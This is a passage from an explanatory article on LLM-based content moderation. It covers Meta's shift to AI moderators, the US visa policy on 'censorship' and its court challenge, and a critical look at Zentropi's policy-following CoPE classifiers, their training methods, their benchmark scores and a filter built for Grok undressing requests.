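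Two years later, in March 2026, Meta announced that it would use LLM-based tools more widely and rely less on outside moderators, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). Meta said the new systems "consistently perform better than our current methods". Five years now looks like a slightly cautious estimate for the start of large-scale adoption, although Meta was keeping human reviewers.

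Meta's statement doesn't include how often the systems are wrong, or about whom. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, welcomed the possible benefits but wanted more evidence. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues called for independent oversight and asked Meta to publish its test results, including those for different cultures and conflict zones. In October the board began research on the subject, described in its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), and invited comments on appeals, audits and when to pass a case to a person.

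CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, responded with an example of coded language. An Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust used a juice box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". Willner had told his Harvard audience that a policy writer can tell the model what a word currently means. But the writer has to learn the code first, and by then users may have switched to another.

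Wisniak concluded in 2025 that automated removal was still too risky, and that its mistakes would fall most heavily on marginalised groups. She preferred using LLMs to suggest a rewording before someone posts, explain a removal or help with an appeal. Bernard also reported research that gives her view some support. Matthew Katsaros of Yale and his colleagues found that people thought less of LLMs than of humans as moderators, but that LLMs could build trust by explaining decisions.

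Willner judges the model by whether it does better than the people it replaces. That seems the right comparison for removals, and only platforms have most of the data needed to make it. Wisniak's suggestions are safer in the meantime, but they leave much of the unpleasant work with human moderators.

At Harvard, Willner also criticised regulators' priorities. He thought policymakers had "missed the boat a little bit" on near-term dangers, though he didn't dismiss long-term ones such as AI-assisted biological weapons. His main near-term example was freely available image models that can produce large amounts of child sexual abuse material, a harm that hardly anyone defends. He also objected to European moves to require human involvement in moderation decisions, because they were based on the assumption that a person would give a better answer.

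He predicted that better sorting of content would lead to more fighting over values, because the exact rules matter more when a platform can enforce them reliably, and each side then has more to gain from controlling their wording. He expected governments to intervene more and thought some might try to write moderation prompts into law, which he considered probably a bad idea.

### Censorship and the visa policy

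When someone at Harvard asked how moderation differs from censorship, Willner said there was no technical line between them, because both involve sorting. He noted that "Mark Zuckerberg does not own any prisons" and reserved the word "censorship" for governments.

Willner admitted that governments could use the same tools for censorship and surveillance, or press companies to do so for them. Concerns raised in Just Security included India's ruling party silencing Muslim critics, and censorship in China, Russia and Iran. Willner's distinction is useful because a government can punish people in ways a company can't. It is harder to apply when a company removes a post because an official has threatened the company, and he accepted that such pressure was already a problem.

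The US State Department used the word much more broadly. In May 2025 it announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considered responsible for censoring Americans. That December it told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or trust and safety.

Willner told the Washington Post that the vetting was cruel, in a story that News India Times also ran as *Tech workers face new H1-B scrutiny as Trump targets ‘censorship’*. "I think it will hurt some people," he said, but he didn't expect it to change much how companies' moderation teams operate. Companies seldom sponsor visas for moderators, because the process is expensive and the jobs aren't well paid or prestigious. This is plausible for frontline moderators but less reassuring for engineers and policy staff. Lawyers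 and researchers weren't sure how far the guidance would reach.

Much of the harm later revealed in court was to people outside the companies. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. Some of its noncitizen members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and it had suspended its in-person events in the United States. On 14 July, in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy. He found that the coalition was likely to succeed in showing that the policy discriminated by viewpoint, in violation of the First Amendment.

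Masnick (2026), in *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US*, welcomed the ruling and, like Willner, argued that only governments, or people acting for them, can censor protected speech. The judge was more neutral about the public disagreement, writing that one person's content moderation is "another's censorship". His ruling is preliminary, and both sides have continued to file arguments over a request to clarify it, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

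## Zentropi and its content classification model, CoPE

Willner and Chakrabarti turned their Stanford research on small moderation models into a company, Zentropi. According to Zentropi's *Content Classifiers That Follow Your Policy*, its classifiers read the customer's own policy, so customers don't have to adopt another company's definition of hate speech. The customer writes a rule in ordinary English and uploads examples with the correct decisions. The software suggests improvements to the rule and sometimes to the decisions. The customer can then run the finished classifier on live content.

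Zentropi existed by 19 December 2024, the date on *CoPE-A*, its published description of its first model. CoPE stands for Content Policy Evaluator. Zentropi previewed its service at the trust and safety conference TrustCon and opened it to everyone on 19 August 2025, according to webfan.website's *Blog.zentropi.ai*, which reproduces the company's blog posts. A free edition classifies text, and since January 2026 paying customers have also been able to classify images.

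Those posts name no investors or paying customers. They claim that the software helped early partners without policy experts go from about 60% accuracy to over 90%, but they don't identify the partners or describe the tests. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges support for the research from Stanford and in-kind help from OpenAI and SafetyKit, a company that makes moderation software.

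### One post with two right answers

The CoPE team developed Contradictory Example Training to stop a model from relying on a preexisting notion of harm instead of the policy it is given. The method trains the model on the same post under policies that require opposite decisions.

The post "Belgians are lazy and stupid" violates a broad hate speech policy that bans insults based on nationality, so the correct label is 1. Under a narrow policy that bans only threats of violence, the correct label is 0. The model receives a policy and a post together and answers 1 or 0, and training adjusts it towards the correct answer. A model that has only learned that posts like this are bad will always get one of the two wrong, so it has to use the policy to get both right.

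The team did this in seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. For each area they wrote a moderate policy, then added or removed prohibitions and exceptions to make four variations, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made tiny changes, such as dropping one group from the list of protected groups. One original policy could produce 15 to 25 versions, each with its own labels for the same posts. Each version had to give a clear answer, whether or not it would be wise to enforce.

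The team used about 60,000 labels to train a version of Google's Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

In March 2026 Zentropi demonstrated the effect with an add-on that scores text word by word as a chatbot writes it. The example, reproduced on webfan.website, is a rant about an incompetent colleague called Bob. The score rose as the insults accumulated under a policy against personal insults, but stayed near zero under a policy against threats of violence. This is a single example chosen by the company, but it shows the behaviour the training was meant to produce.

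The method removes the shortcut only for posts on which the policies disagree. If all the hate speech policies ban a call to murder a group, the model can still learn that such calls are always violations. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that a model trained on both extremes can follow any policy in between, but their argument doesn't cover policies outside that range.

### Two wordings of one policy

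If a policy is vague, such as one that just bans "offensive content", the model can go back to guessing from its general sense of what is offensive, much as Facebook's early moderators did. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore wanted policies that people working separately would apply the same way, with an agreement score of at least 0.9. Having people label everything several times would have been very slow, so they developed a procedure they call Binocular Labeling.

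The team wrote a policy and asked Claude 3 Opus, an LLM from Anthropic, to reword it as much as possible while keeping the meaning. SafetyKit's software, which ran on GPT-4, then labelled the same posts under both versions. The team read only the posts whose labels differed, decided which label was more faithful to the original policy, and used what they learned to rewrite that policy. They repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9.

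Suppose the original bans "attacks" on a group and the rewritten version bans "hostile statements". The software might flag a sarcastic joke under only one of them. Someone then reads the joke, realises that the policy doesn't mention sarcasm, and adds a sentence about it.

This procedure finds loose wording efficiently, but it doesn't measure clarity as the team defined it, which is agreement among people. It checks only whether GPT-4 assigns the same labels under two wordings. If GPT-4 mislabels a slur under one wording, it will probably do so under the other, so the labels will match and nobody will review them. People made final corrections to the training labels, but they again concentrated on the disagreements. The team doesn't report a test in which several people applied the finished policies independently.

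### The scores against GPT-4o

The team compared the model, CoPE-A, with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. They measured precision, the share of flagged posts that broke the policy, and recall, the share of violations that the model caught. CoPE-A had 89% precision and 93% recall on hate speech. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 91%.

| Test | CoPE-A F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|
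| Hate speech (internal) | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech (Ethos, external) | 84% | 84% |
| Toxicity (internal) | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content (internal) | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm (internal) | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment (internal) | 73% | 30% |

These are very good results for a model that the team says is about 1% of the size of the leading ones. It can answer in under a fifth of a second, and a platform that checks every post needs a model this small and fast.

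The F1 score doesn't show which kinds of errors each model makes, though. For every 100 hateful posts, CoPE-A would catch 93 and wrongly flag about 11 harmless ones, while GPT-4o would catch 78 and wrongly flag two or three. A platform that worries most about deleting harmless posts might prefer GPT-4o, despite its lower score.

Wrong flags also make up a larger share of all flags on a real site, where violations are rare. If half the test posts were hateful, CoPE-A wrongly flagged about 11.5% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, on a site where only 1% of posts are hateful, it would catch 93 of the 100 hateful posts in every 10,000 and wrongly flag more than 1,100 others. It should do better on a real site, because most harmless posts aren't borderline, but its precision could still be lower than the 89% measured in the test.

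CoPE-A's lead also disappeared on Ethos, the only outside test in the table. The team labeled the internal tests in much the same way as the training data. The policies in those tests were new to CoPE-A but were variations on its training policies. Unlike GPT-4o, CoPE-A had therefore been trained on how this team decides what violates a policy.

The strangest result is for harassment, where GPT-4o made no wrong flags but caught only 17% of violations, far below its recall in other categories. CoPE-A also did worst on harassment, and the team couldn't tell whether this was because the data were inconsistent or because harassment is hard to classify.

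The team tested the model only in English and did not systematically audit how it treats different demographic groups. They say they tested all seven areas, but they gave no scores for violent threats or drug sales. The scores in the December 2025 paper are the same as those on the model's page a year earlier, so GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper came out.

### CoPE-B

Zentropi released a second generation of CoPE in May 2026. The text model has 25.2 billion parameters but uses 3.8 billion of them for each piece of text, which keeps it fast, according to Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*. It accepts up to 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of policy and content together, up from 8,000.

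A companion model, described in Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, also classifies images and video. It requires a commercial licence. All its published scores are for text, because Zentropi knows of no standard test for image classifiers that follow a supplied policy. The company launched image classification in January with an earlier model and demonstrated the feature with a cat detector that achieved a perfect score.

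Zentropi tested the new models on relabelled data and this time reported results for all seven areas. The table below shows F1 scores for the two text models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Gemma 4, the Google model from which Zentropi made CoPE-B.

| Area | CoPE-A | CoPE-B | Gemma 4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 81% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Toxicity | 77% | 80% | 65% | 58% |
| Sexual content | 95% | 81% | 87% | 88% |
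| Self-harm | 91% | 93% | 84% | 93% |
| Harassment | 71% | 72% | 65% | 74% |
| Violence | 76% | 75% | 63% | 66% |
| Drugs | 68% | 76% | 81% | 76% |
| Average | 80% | 81% | 76% | 78% |

CoPE-A scored ten points lower on hate speech than in the original test and six points higher on sexual content. Presumably only the test had changed, so differences of a few points between models don't mean much. GPT-5.4 also did slightly better than either on harassment, where GPT-4o had done badly.

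CoPE-B beats GPT-5.4 by three points on average, and the whole lead comes from toxicity. Without that area, both models average 81%.

In November 2025, Zentropi argued that a common definition of toxicity, content likely to make people leave a discussion, requires moderators to predict how strangers will react. Its own policy instead covers hostility towards people taking part in the conversation and excludes harsh criticism of their work. Willner had taken the same approach to writing rules at Facebook. GPT-5.4 caught every toxic post in the test, but only 41% of the posts it flagged broke the policy. It may have been applying the everyday meaning of "toxic" instead of the policy's narrower one, which contradictory training is supposed to prevent. If so, the toxicity result would be the best evidence for Zentropi's method, although Zentropi also wrote the policy and the labels.

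The comparison with Gemma 4 shows more clearly what Zentropi's training adds. The training raised the score by 15 points on toxicity and 12 on violence, made almost no difference on hate speech, and lowered the scores for drugs and sexual content. Zentropi says customers can fix the weakness on sexual content by writing a policy that better matches their own examples. It has also promised a separate test of how well the model changes its decisions when the policy changes. This ability is the product's main selling point, and an average F1 score measures it only indirectly.

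### Sensitivity to wording, and OpenAI's rival

Konstantinos Palla and colleagues argued in 2025 that LLMs give inconsistent decisions when prompted with a policy, because small changes in phrasing affect the answer. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite this as a reason to train a specialised model. Training CoPE-A on policies in many different wordings should help, but they don't report how often its decisions change when someone rewords a policy without changing its meaning. Zentropi advises customers moving to CoPE-B to revise their policies, because the best phrasing for the old model may not be the best for the new one, so policy writers still have to learn how a particular model responds to wording.

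OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a policy and a piece of content, but it returns its reasoning along with its decision, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version scored 46.3% on OpenAI's test with multiple policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5. Those figures aren't comparable with CoPE's F1 scores because they come from a different test. In Zentropi's tests, the smaller version averaged 75%, six points behind CoPE-B.

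CoPE outputs only a 1 or a 0, with no explanation. Willner had praised such explanations at Harvard, but his own model omits them for speed. The team hopes to add them later.

ROOST, a nonprofit co-founded by OpenAI that develops open safety tools, suggests combining the two kinds of model by using a fast classifier on everything and a slower reasoning model on the hard cases. It found that CoPE-B answered in under a second on ordinary graphics processors, even with a long policy. It also complained that there are no reliable benchmarks for choosing between such models. The problem extends to images, where Piao (2026) notes that existing tests typically use a single fixed policy. In Piao's experiments, reinforcement learning worked better than the kind of fine-tuning that Zentropi uses, because the model adapted to new policies without forgetting what it had learned.

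Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has tried both CoPE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. In March 2026 its engineers questioned whether a model that only answers yes or no was worth pursuing, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy CoPE-A on LiftWing*. They went ahead, but the server froze on policies of nearly 8,000 tokens, so they capped the input at 4,096. In June they installed CoPE-B in the same experimental space and removed the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy CoPE-B-A4B on LiftWing*. They gave no reason for removing it and published no accuracy results, so the trial isn't much of an endorsement of CoPE yet.

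### A weaker licence

Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledged that a model that can be used to enforce any policy can also be used to enforce a censor's. They gave the example of Russia's communications regulator, which already uses machine learning to find unwanted content. They recommended releasing such models under a licence that bans mass surveillance and lets the developer restrict access after a violation. They knew these terms would be hard to enforce, but thought they would help in countries that respect the rule of law. The page for CoPE-A lists surveillance as a prohibited use.

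Five months after the paper, Zentropi released the CoPE-B text model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such ban. The model's page only lists surveillance among "discouraged uses". The company wanted every platform to have access to the model, and it still invites research on preventing misuse. The stricter licence would not have stopped a government intent on censorship. The team had argued for having one because it might deter a surveillance contractor in a country with working courts.

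### The filter for Grok

Willner used Zentropi's tools to build his January 2026 filter for requests asking Grok to undress real people. He described what he wanted to block and supplied examples. The software produced a decent first draft of the policy in half an hour, and he spent another half hour on difficult cases. Finding the examples took longer than drafting the policy because he had an experimental AI agent collect them instead of doing it himself.

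The filter was designed to catch one-word commands such as "strip", coded phrases, hypothetical questions and requests in several languages, but not to flag requests for new pictures of fictional characters.

Willner expected the filter to do somewhat worse on new examples. He also noted that users were hardly disguising their requests. They had little reason to while Grok was complying, but a working filter would give them one. Three days earlier, Zentropi had warned in its announcement of image classification, as reproduced by webfan.website, that filtering prompts "only gets you so far", because users find creative phrasings and an innocent request can produce a bad picture.

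Willner's conclusion that xAI had chosen not to prevent the harm would hold even if his filter worked poorly. A list of banned words would block a request from someone who typed "undress" under a stranger's photo. Willner also reported that xAI was blocking such requests only where the law required it. That is stronger evidence of a choice than the filter he built in an hour, because if the company could block the requests in one country, it could have blocked them in others.

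The claim is too broad to apply to platforms in general. A company that blocks obvious requests but misses disguised ones may be trying to catch both and failing, and his test can't show how often that would happen.
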